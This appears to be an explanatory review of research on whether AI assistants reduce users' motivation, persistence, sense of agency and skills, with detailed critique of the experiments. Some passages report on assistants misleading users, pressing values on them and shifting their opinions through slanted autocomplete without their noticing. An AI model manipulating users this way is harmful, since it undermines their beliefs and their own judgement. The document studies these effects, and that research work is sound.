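# Does pervasive AI assistance erode human agency and intrinsic motivation?

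## What could be eroded, and how it is measured

AI assistants are programs that write, translate, summarise, code and give advice in response to requests in ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which learn language from very large collections of text. People use them at work, at school and in private life, and often hand over a whole task rather than ask for help with part of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that in the most common kind of exchange on one major platform (32.6% of the total), the user delegates a task and receives the result. Roughly one in eight conversations concerns coursework.

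Psychologists have long studied how help affects the person who receives it. Experiments on physically guiding a learner's movements date from the 1930s. AI assistants have revived interest in the subject because they can take over thinking and deciding as well as remembering and calculating. Critics fear that heavy users will lose interest in their work, give up sooner on hard problems, feel less in charge, and forget or never acquire the skills they hand over. Some connect these fears with gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces them there, with no sudden takeover. Other researchers expect assistants to make work more meaningful and let people do harder work.

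### Five claims in one question

"Erosion" could mean a decline in any of the five things below, and a study that measures one of them settles little about the others.

| What might fall | Meaning | Common ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | Doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, not for pay or praise | Questions about interest; whether people go on with an activity once nobody rewards them for it |
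| Persistence | Willingness to keep working on a hard problem when giving up costs nothing | Time before quitting; share of problems skipped |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of being the one who causes an action and its outcome | Ratings of control; estimates of the time between action and outcome |
| Effective agency | The actual ability to form one's own judgements, act on them and change outcomes, whatever one feels | Shifts in opinion under a biased assistant; ratings of real conversations |
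| Skill | What a person can do without help | Tests with the assistant removed |

Gamblers bet more when they place the bet themselves than when someone else does it for them, although the odds are the same. Placing the bet increases their sense of agency but not their power over the outcome. Conversely, in an experiment that varied how much a computer assisted its users, a high level of assistance weakened their sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) recount both results in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* and add that the sense of agency is itself two things.

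People's sense of agency includes both an immediate feeling and a considered judgement. Psychologists measure the feeling through intentional binding: when people act voluntarily and cause a clear outcome, they perceive the gap between the two as shorter than it was. Experimenters can therefore ask people to estimate the gap without mentioning control. They measure the judgement by asking people afterwards to rate it on a scale. Didion and colleagues had participants give an instruction to a computer that then acted for them. Binding appeared for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. Yet participants did judge that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. A study using only one measure could therefore have found that people either kept or lost their sense of agency over the outcome, depending on the measure. The tasks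 were much simpler than asking an assistant to write a report. In the first experiment, the "instruction" was a press of the space bar or an arrow key.

Effective agency is harder to define. In the working definition from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead this person about what lives there, press them to weigh the economy above the trees, or draft a public comment that does not reflect what they think. In the last case, the person could still have written the comment alone, so their skill is intact but their effective agency has suffered. Conversely,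 someone who gains GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but, on this definition, no power that matters.

The definition covers whether people act on their values but not whether their actions change anything. It is also hard to apply, because transcripts rarely reveal a user's values. When Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with that company's assistant, Claude, they therefore mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than its occurrence. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so satisfaction is a poor measure of effective agency. People may also not notice an assistant's influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people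 wrote about public issues with slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them were unaware of it.

### Why help could feed interest or starve it

Self-determination theory, the standard account of intrinsic motivation, grew out of experiments in the early 1970s in which paying people for an interesting activity left them less inclined to do it afterwards than before. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, trace such results to three psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in what one does. Competence is a sense of mastery and of being able to succeed and grow. Relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection with other people. Interest grows or fades depending on how well circumstances satisfy these needs, and autonomy and competence usually matter more than relatedness.

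Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, and they complain that people confuse it with independence. Someone who gladly follows an assistant's plan can be fully autonomous in this sense, while someone whose employer orders them to use the assistant may not be.

Help from an assistant could either satisfy or frustrate people's need to feel competent. Positive feedback, such as praise, raises intrinsic motivation only when people feel responsible for the good performance. People also need a challenge that suits their level. An assistant that gets a programmer past one baffling error and leaves the rest of the program to them could meet both conditions. If it writes the whole program instead, it removes the challenge, and the programmer may not regard the praised work as their own.

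Some classroom evidence is consistent with this. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes a study in which students were more autonomously motivated if their teachers offered hints when they were stuck, and less so if their teachers told them the answers. Autonomous motivation includes intrinsic motivation, but also the motivation to do dull work because one believes in it. These findings are correlations, and it may be that keen students prompt teachers to give more hints. They also concern human teachers, so applying them to software is an inference.

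Researchers have only begun to apply the theory directly to AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 360 employees in three waves and found that those who used AI more felt better at work, through a greater sense of meaning and engagement. They explain this by the three needs, but their model does not include the needs as pathways. People who already liked their jobs may also have taken to AI more readily.

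### Loss and learning forgone

Suppose a translator scores 70 out of 100 on a test passage when working alone and 90 with an AI assistant. After a year of daily use, she takes a comparable test alone and scores 65. Her assisted performance (how well she does with the assistant) is 20 points above her best score alone, but her unaided performance (how well she does without it) has dropped by 5 points. An employer who sees only her assisted work would notice the improvement but not the drop.

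Fan puts this in symbols. Let Y be the immediate output, K₀ a person's unaided capability at the start, and K₁ the same capability after a period of use. The change in capability is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

For the translator, Y is 90 and ΔK is 65 − 70 = −5. We cannot infer the sign of ΔK from the size of Y.

Her result is a loss because she does worse than she did before. Losing a skill through lack of use is called deskilling. Many experiments on learners instead compare people who practised with help to people who practised without it. Suppose two trainees both start at 40, and a year later the one who used an assistant scores 55 alone while the other scores 65. Neither has lost skill, but the assisted trainee has gained 15 points instead of 25. If the assistant had done all the work that teaches translation, that trainee might still be at 40. Failing to acquire a skill in the first place is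 called never-skilling. A headline that AI "lowered scores" could describe the translator or the trainee, but their problems call for different remedies.

Each comparison has a weakness. The translator's score might have fallen to 65 even if she had never used an assistant, because the second test was harder or her work had changed, so a before-and-after comparison also needs a comparison group. The trainee comparison depends on the two groups being alike at the start, which researchers usually try to achieve by assigning people at random.

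### Offloading and desirable difficulties

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a tool, to do mental work you would otherwise do yourself. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review that helped to define the field, gives the example of programming a phone to remind you of an appointment. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* notes that, in experiments, reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less.

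Cognitive offloading, or relying on an external aid instead of memory, can improve performance on a task but weaken later memory of it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments, each with 172 participants, who copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time. In the first experiment, half the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original, so they looked back less and relied more on memory. They did worse than the other half at the copying but better on a surprise memory test. When participants could choose how much to offload, warning them about the test did not remove the harm to memory. But when they were forced to offload as much as possible and also told about the test, the harm almost disappeared. Intending to learn seems to matter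 a good deal, at least for pictures and over the length of a laboratory session.

Performance after a tool is removed without warning is hard to interpret. According to *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory alone. They may never have stored the material, but *Let it go*, a study of trusted reminders, cautions that the drop may also come from recall habits that depend on the reminder, or from surprise at finding it gone. Any trial that switches off an AI assistant halfway through and treats the next score as a measure of skill has the same problem.

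In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down in practice but make what they learn last longer. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) explains the effect by distinguishing a memory's storage strength, which is how well someone has learned a thing, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at this moment. The easier a thing is to retrieve now, the less storage strength another round of study or recall adds, so some forgetting makes the next attempt more useful.

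Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of results consistent with this. In one experiment, people learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them. The guided group did better than the unguided group during training and on the first tests, but six weeks later it did worse, and no better than people who had only watched. In a study of memory for word lists, repeated reading led to better recall than repeated self-testing after five minutes (50% versus 28%). After two days, self-testing was slightly ahead (25% versus 23%), so its main effect was to slow forgetting.

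Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to overcome it. An assistant that removes an obstacle the learner could not overcome therefore need not reduce learning. People are also bad judges of their own progress. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students picked cramming as more effective than spaced study, although spaced study works better. Users' reports that they learn a lot from an assistant deserve the same suspicion.

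### Three statistical terms

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Fan reports a d of −0.42 from one set of trials on unaided performance after AI help. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gap of about 6 points.

An odds ratio compares two groups on a yes-or-no outcome by dividing the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio tends to make the difference between groups sound bigger than it is. If 40% of one group revise their essays and 20% of another do, the first rate is double the second, but the odds ratio is about 2.7.

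A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Small studies give wide intervals. When an interval for d includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but often also with a sizeable one, so "no significant difference" does not show that there was no harm.

### What usage logs and trials leave unmeasured

Fan describes a measurement gap between usage logs and controlled trials. Companies that run assistants hold enormous records of how people use them. The best-known public source, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations. These logs contain the task, the style of the exchange and the output (Y), but not the user's unaided skill (K₀ and K₁). Controlled trials do measure unaided skill, but in samples of tens of people to about a thousand. The largest total in Fan's list is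 1,222 adults, spread over several trials.

The two kinds of data also cover different people. Most trials recruit students and novices, whose skills are still forming, while the logs lean towards skilled work. Across 670 American occupations, Fan found average AI exposure of 12–13% in those that require a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1% in those that require little preparation. The correlation between required education and exposure was 0.425, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.49. But these figures describe occupations, and the logs don't record whether a user is new to a particular task, as an experienced engineer is when learning an unfamiliar programming library.

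Another limit of trials is that researchers can randomly assign an interface, such as one that gives hints or one that gives answers, but not how much thinking each person then does. Someone can click through hints passively, or check a ready-made answer line by line. Only three of the trials in Fan's review randomised the kind of help. In the others, researchers randomised access to an assistant or compared users with non-users, then examined how people had used it. If people who asked for explanations in such a study learned more than those who asked for solutions, the first group may have been stronger students to begin with.

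An adaptive-learning platform and a competitive-programming site are exceptions to the gap because they operate at scale and measure skill through tests or ratings built into the service. General-purpose assistants have no comparable measures. Fan tried to build a substitute from public data on 181 university students whose conversations with an assistant could be matched to their grades. The students scored much better on assignments, with AI available, than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the difference in scores could not be attributed to AI.

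Fan concludes that current evidence does not support any claim of harm or benefit across the whole population. The review is not systematic, and most of its usage data come from a single company, but fixing those weaknesses would not supply the missing test scores. Fan proposes linking students' usage logs, with their consent, to unaided tests before and after a period of use, including delayed tests and new kinds of problem. Effects are likely to be weaker in ordinary use than in trials, so Fan advises planning for an effect size (d) of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would require thousands of students rather than hundreds.

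## Interest and enjoyment in work after AI help

The best-known evidence that AI help makes work less interesting comes from *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. It is usually cited for an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. Both figures describe how participants felt about their next task, which they did without AI.

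### The task after the assisted one

Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone (Braun, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, 2025). Participants rated their control, motivation and boredom after each task (Dataconomy, *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, 2025), so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed between tasks.

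People did better work with ChatGPT. Their performance reviews, for example, were longer and more analytical. The improvement did not carry over to the task they later did alone, and Dataconomy reports that former ChatGPT users sometimes did slightly worse on it than people who had never had help.

The 11% and 20% are averages across the studies, taken from the researchers' own summary for *Harvard Business Review*, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*. People who worked alone throughout stayed roughly steady. The sense of control was lower with ChatGPT and recovered when people went back to working alone, the opposite of the pattern for motivation.

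An 11% drop in motivation between tasks could mean that ChatGPT harmed people's motivation on the second task, or only that it made the first more enjoyable. Suppose people who always work alone rate their motivation at 4.5 out of 7 on both tasks. If ChatGPT users drop 11%, from 4.5 to 4.0, the assistant has left them less interested than they would otherwise have been. If they drop 11% from 5.0 to 4.45, the assistant made the first task more enjoyable and the second was about as enjoyable as usual.

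Wu and colleagues suggest that people lose their connection to a task when they don't feel in charge of it. That may well be true of the assisted task, but it doesn't explain the later drop in motivation well, because that drop came just as people regained control. Under self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a source of interest, motivation should if anything have risen. The timing better fits a contrast effect, in which doing all of a task yourself feels tedious after an assistant has done the hard parts of the previous one.

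Such a contrast would still matter to someone who switches between assisted and unassisted work all day, but it would not necessarily accumulate. The researchers reasonably warn that lower motivation could lead over time to disengagement and even burnout, but experiments that compare one task with the next cannot test this.

A longer series of solo tasks could show whether motivation drops after AI help only because of the contrast with the assisted task. If so, it should recover by the third or fourth solo task. Giving some people a human helper for the first task would also help, since losing any good help might be dispiriting. The registered plan for *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* includes part of this comparison. Participants design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another person, then answer questions about their intrinsic motivation. But they answer straight after the joint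 task, so their answers can't show how people feel when the helper is gone.

### Smaller rewards for extra effort

An assistant could also lead people to put in less effort without making the work duller. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied 219 illustrators. They describe the participants as professionals, but the average age was about 23 and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

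Each artist illustrated two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 artists chosen at random could use an image generator, while the other 51 again worked without it. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The artists filmed themselves at work, and experts who didn't know who had used AI scored snapshots from every 15 minutes of the recordings.

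With AI, the average picture reached 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. AI-assisted pictures barely improved after the first hour, while pictures made without AI kept improving for about two hours. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality was no longer statistically significant. Access to the tool cut working time by 24 minutes on average.

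A little notation makes the mechanism clearer. Let Q(t) be the quality of a picture after t minutes, and let c be the smallest improvement per minute that an artist considers worth the trouble. The artist works until

Q′(t) = c

where Q′(t) is the rate at which quality is still improving. AI raises Q, but after the initial surge it lowers Q′, so the artist reaches the stopping point sooner. The data fit this account. When the previous quarter of an hour had brought 10 points less improvement, artists were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop, and this figure was much the same with and without AI.

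So c seems not to have changed. Chen and colleagues describe the shorter sessions as a loss of motivation, but they inferred motivation from when the artists stopped and did not ask whether they enjoyed the work. Their results suggest that the artists cared about quality as much as before and stopped sooner because extra work achieved less. The cash prizes also make the experiment a weak test of intrinsic motivation.

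The effect on quality was milder than the paper's title implies. Average quality rose by a statistically insignificant 0.15 standard deviations. Of the artists with access to AI, 36% scored lower on their second picture than on their first, and most of those had also spent less time on it. Some would surely have scored lower even without AI, so 36% is not the share whose work AI made worse.

Chen and colleagues expect the same pattern throughout knowledge work. They argue that if reaching excellence still takes as long as before, a faster start must mean slower progress later. That follows, but the premise may not last. They ran the experiment in 2024, and a tool that also sped up the finishing touches, or allowed a higher final standard, could keep extra effort worthwhile.

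### Who has the ideas

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied which part of the work people kept. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day, and they assigned the students at random to one of three ways of working with it:

- **Human Confirmation:** ChatGPT came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story. Students could accept or reject its output but had instructions not to add ideas of their own.
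- **Human Creativity:** Students came up with the idea and the outline themselves, and ChatGPT did the drafting and editing.
- **Copilot:** Students and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

The three groups saved similar amounts of time, but students in the Human Confirmation group were less satisfied than the others. Their rating of how far the process let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, and the other groups showed no comparable fall. They also expressed less pride in their stories. One student reported feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

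This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each student's ratings had changed between the two days. In an earlier version of the paper, *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration* (2024), they wrote that excluding people from the creative tasks lowers satisfaction. In the November 2026 version, they more cautiously describe creative control as "associated with" greater satisfaction. A total ban on contributing ideas is also an extreme condition that few people would choose.

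Readers found the Human Confirmation stories less interesting, so the students may have been disappointed with the story rather than with their part in it. An experiment in which people with less freedom got better results would distinguish between these explanations, and *Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports one.

In that experiment, 274 people supervised simulated drones through ten critical situations, and an AI offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. Those given only one option performed better, because the AI was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the single session. So people can find work less meaningful when they have nothing left to decide, even if they do it well.

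If the same is true of everyday assistants, which part of a job people hand over may affect their interest more than how often they use AI. For example, a novelist who lets an assistant choose the plot may give up the reason she started writing, while one who only has it check her grammar gives up little that she enjoys.

### Experiments with no loss or a gain

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect on intrinsic motivation. In the study, 117 university students wrote an essay in English, their second language, and then spent an hour revising it. The researchers randomly assigned each student ChatGPT, a human writing expert, a set of automated writing checks or no extra help. Afterwards, students with ChatGPT averaged 3.51 on interest and enjoyment, compared with 3.29 for those with no extra help, and the differences among the four groups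 were not significant (p = 0.358).

The means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.34 in ChatGPT's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8. A large loss of interest is therefore unlikely, but the result is compatible with a small loss or a considerable gain.

ChatGPT users improved their essays more than any other group, but they felt no more competent than students without help (2.77 versus 2.78). They may have credited ChatGPT with the improvement, although the researchers did not test this.

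These results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because Fan and colleagues asked about the task that students had just done with help, not a later one without it. They also set up ChatGPT to give advice rather than write the essay, which left the ideas to the student. But in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, an experiment with 225 university students, ChatGPT improved performance in creative writing but made the experience less rewarding.

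Reviews of education research are more favourable. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which students who learned with AI became more motivated than students taught in the usual way. Fan and colleagues survey more mixed evidence. Several studies are positive, but a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found no significant gain in motivation from chatbots. In one experiment on spoken language practice, human partners kept learners more interested than a chatbot did.

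Some of the positive studies compared existing classes instead of randomly assigning students, so the classes may have differed in other ways, such as the teacher. Novelty could also account for part of the gain. A student who enjoys a course more with an assistant may still enjoy the next unassisted assignment less.

### What surveys of workers can show

Several surveys link AI use to more engaging work. In *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, employees who collaborated more with AI were more engaged, apparently because they found their work more meaningful and had more confidence in their creativity. A three-wave survey by Zhang and colleagues also linked AI use to feeling better at work. They cite research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions alongside the AI and remained accountable for the outcome.

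Software developers seem less enthusiastic. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half disagreed that AI makes their work more fulfilling, and the average response was neutral on whether it improves motivation. Developers mostly valued AI for saving time and effort.

A correlation between AI use and engagement cannot show which caused the other. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers and found that people with more intrinsic motivation were more likely to have adopted AI, even after adjusting for age, education, occupation and income. AI users would therefore seem more motivated than non-users even if AI had no effect on their motivation. Employers who offer both interesting work and the latest tools could produce the same pattern.

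Job satisfaction is also a poor measure of interest in the work. Suh and Oh asked AI users how the technology had changed their satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each 1% of working time saved was associated with a rise of about 0.04 points, even among people whose output had changed by the same amount. AI users saved 3.8% of their time on average and spent part of the time saved on breaks. Someone may like a job more because it leaves more time for breaks, without finding the work more interesting.

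The survey also asked which tasks gave people a sense of achievement. After workers adopted AI, the share of their time spent on these tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, so an average across the whole workforce would hide both changes.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect some loss of enjoyment. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. These ratings contradict the common assumption that AI will mainly take over drudgery.

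However, the workers rated the tasks, not the experience of doing them with AI. The researchers counted a task as exposed if AI could plausibly perform it or substantially speed it up. A designer may enjoy designing more if AI lets them try ten ideas in the time one used to take, but they lose the task if their manager sends the brief straight to an AI.

### Following workers over time

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 Chinese employees who already used AI at work, and again a month later, which helps show whether AI use or lower motivation came first. Employees who had used AI more at the start were slightly less intrinsically motivated a month later than their earlier motivation would have predicted. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with motivation 0.11 standard deviations lower.

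The association between AI use and motivation a month later depends on the choice of adjustments, though it may still be real. The simple correlation was −0.066, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The association became significant only after Wang and Li adjusted for earlier motivation, burnout, age and income. A heavy workload could also have led people to use AI and reduced their interest in work over the same period.

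The main analysis also suggested that burned-out employees went on to use AI more, though a second version of the model did not support this. If the effect is real, some of the apparent harm from AI arises because people who are already exhausted turn to it more.

Other studies that followed people over time are more encouraging, but they didn't measure intrinsic motivation. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) tracked three software teams at a large consulting firm and found a positive overall effect on satisfaction, though it varied by task. Three teams at one company are too few to rule out other causes. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Chinese design students kept a diary for 14 teaching days. They felt slightly more capable the day after heavier AI use, and they used AI slightly more the day after feeling more capable.

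This evidence doesn't settle what happens to people's interest after six months or a year of daily use. *When AI performs, what remains?* (October 2026) still called for long-term field studies and warned that effects seen immediately after an assistant is removed may not reflect lasting change. A useful trial would give some employees an assistant months before others and regularly survey both groups on how interesting they find their unassisted work.

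*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) seemed to offer field evidence but deserves no weight. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed to have studied an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Futurism, the paper purported to show that the tool sped up discovery but made the workforce less happy. MIT disowned the work in May 2025 after a confidential review, as The Decoder reports in *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, as having "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Major newspapers and journals had already covered the paper, so its claim about unhappy scientists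 still circulates.

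## Persistence when the assistant is taken away

People who find an unaided task duller may still finish it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help makes people give up sooner, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without an AI assistant, then did three more alone. In every experiment, people who had lost an assistant solved fewer and skipped more of the last three problems than those who had never had one. The evidence that they solved fewer is fairly good, but the evidence that they were less persistent comes mostly from one small experiment.

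### What a skipped problem means

Every problem had a "skip" button that participants could use without penalty, and the instructions told them that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right. Someone who only wanted the money could skip everything, finish early and earn a better hourly rate. Anyone who worked at a problem did so for some other reason, such as interest, pride or a sense of duty. More skipping suggests that these reasons no longer outweighed the effort.

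Skipping is an imperfect measure of persistence. A person who can't remember how to divide fractions may skip because trying would be pointless, so a lack of skill can look like a lack of persistence. Someone who types a random number has given up without skipping. In the third experiment, the researchers partly dealt with random answers by counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the question that fast.

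### Two experiments with fractions

In Experiment 1, participants did 12 fraction problems and then three final ones. Those who had used ChatGPT solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

These gaps are unreliable because Liu and colleagues excluded participants who failed the opening problems, even though the AI group could use ChatGPT on them. This removed 43 of 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of 191 people in the AI group (3%). The blogger Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* that this makes the experiment useless.

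Suppose the ChatGPT group and the control group each have 100 people. In each group, 75 are good at fractions and solve 80% of the final problems, while 25 are weak and solve 20%. If AI help has no effect on the final problems, both groups average 65%. If everyone who fails the opening problems is then excluded, the control group loses its 25 weak members and its average rises to 80%. The 25 weak people with ChatGPT pass the opening problems and stay, so their group still averages 65%. The exclusion rule alone produces a 15-point gap.

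Excluding these people may not explain the whole gap in the real experiment. If the excluded people in both groups would have solved 30% of the final problems, including them would shrink the gap from 17 points to about 6.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in Experiment 2 by having everyone do three practice problems without help before learning which group they were in. The exclusions then affected both groups about equally (12% of the AI group and 13% of controls). Controls also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost a form of help. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls 77%, again a gap of 6 points. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not statistically significant.

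Dropout from an online study can also distort a comparison if one group loses more of its weak or unmotivated members. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 143 AI users and 140 controls who had solved all three practice problems. The AI group still solved fewer of the final problems (78% versus 85%, p = 0.03), but the difference in skipping was small and again not significant (7% versus 5%, p = 0.47).

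### Reading comprehension

Experiment 3 used questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each question gave two short texts and, in most cases, asked how the author of one would respond to the other. Participants answered five questions with or without help from GPT-5, then three alone. Exclusions based on an attention check and an unaided practice question left 168 of the 201 participants.

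This time both differences were significant. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while controls solved 89% and skipped 1%. But 8% is about 20 skipped questions out of 255, and a few people could account for them. When Liu and colleagues removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell to 6%, which was still significantly above the controls' 1% (p = 0.019).

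| Experiment | Solved (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions, flawed exclusions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| 2: fractions | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3: reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The last column is the share solved divided by the share attempted. In Experiment 3, the AI group was still 7 points behind on the questions people attempted, so skipping explains only about half of the effect. Health Nerd's second criticism is that skipping explains almost all of it, because skipped questions were counted as wrong.

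Pooling Experiments 2 and 3, with more weight on the more precise result, gives about 5 percentage points more skipping after AI help (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 8). The non-significant result in Experiment 2 does not show that AI help left persistence unchanged.

However, the two groups received different instructions in both experiments. Liu and colleagues "highly" encouraged controls to take their time and, in Experiment 2, to use pen and paper. They told participants in the AI group to use the assistant however they liked. Some of the difference in skipping may therefore come from encouragement that only the controls received.

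### People who asked for answers

In Experiment 2, the harm was concentrated in the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, which was close to the control group's results.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the harm. People who wanted to finish quickly may have asked for answers while they could and skipped problems when they couldn't. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the practice problems, but three easy problems measure skill only roughly and patience even less well.

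The people who chose not to use the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the controls, even though both groups had worked without AI throughout. This gap suggests that the practice problems missed a difference between the groups. The choice not to use AI probably reflected an ability or attitude that also helped on the final problems.

Other studies have the same difficulty. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a player of the board game Othello who asked an assistant for the next move in every message and later did poorly alone. In another experiment with fractions, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that people who requested complete answers more often did worse on a later unaided test. But people who were less confident in their ability to do fractions alone both requested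 more answers and scored lower. The link between requests and scores remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence, though one question about confidence can't capture every difference between people.

In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned how people used AI to write essays on public policy. They told one group to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, while another wrote without AI. Everyone then wrote a second essay alone, 15–20 minutes later. Raters who didn't know which group an essay came from scored the reasoning in the second essay 0.38 points lower on a seven-point scale for those who had adopted AI text than for those who had written without AI (d = −0.28). A third group, who had to draft a position before seeing any AI text, did not score lower than the group without AI.

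So copying can worsen unaided work soon afterwards, at least when an experimenter tells people to copy. Copying did not clearly make people give up. Those who had copied AI text spent about as long on the second essay as those who had worked alone (11.8 minutes versus 11.5), although the 10–12 minute limit left little room for a difference. More of them dropped out before finishing it (13% versus 9%), but dropout did not differ significantly among the three groups.

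### Why people might give up sooner

The simplest explanation for the results of the three experiments is that the AI group had less practice. One of the final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared earlier in the session. Controls had tried it themselves, while many in the AI group had probably only seen ChatGPT's solution. People who are less sure how to solve a problem are also more likely to skip it. But practice is a less convincing explanation for Experiment 3, which tested reading comprehension. Five questions are unlikely to improve an adult's comprehension much, though they may help with the format, and the gaps in both solving and skipping were larger than in Experiment 2.

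Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that working alone feels harder once people expect answers in seconds. A similar contrast may explain why people in Wu and colleagues' experiments reported more boredom on an unaided task after using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues add that people who never struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up too early.

Maier and colleagues found little difference in how hard unaided work felt after practice with or without an AI assistant. On a nine-point scale, people who had practised with the assistant rated the mental effort of the unaided test at 7.8 on average, compared with 7.6 for those who had practised without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, most people with the assistant never requested a complete answer, so their expectations may not have changed much.

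People could also have skipped more because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. Health Nerd suggests that people would probably make less effort after losing a calculator too, which would not show that calculators harm the brain. Controls also lost a sidebar, which was meant to account for this annoyance, but losing a list of tips is hardly comparable to losing a program that does the work. However, people who had mainly asked for hints lost the same assistant and skipped no more than controls.

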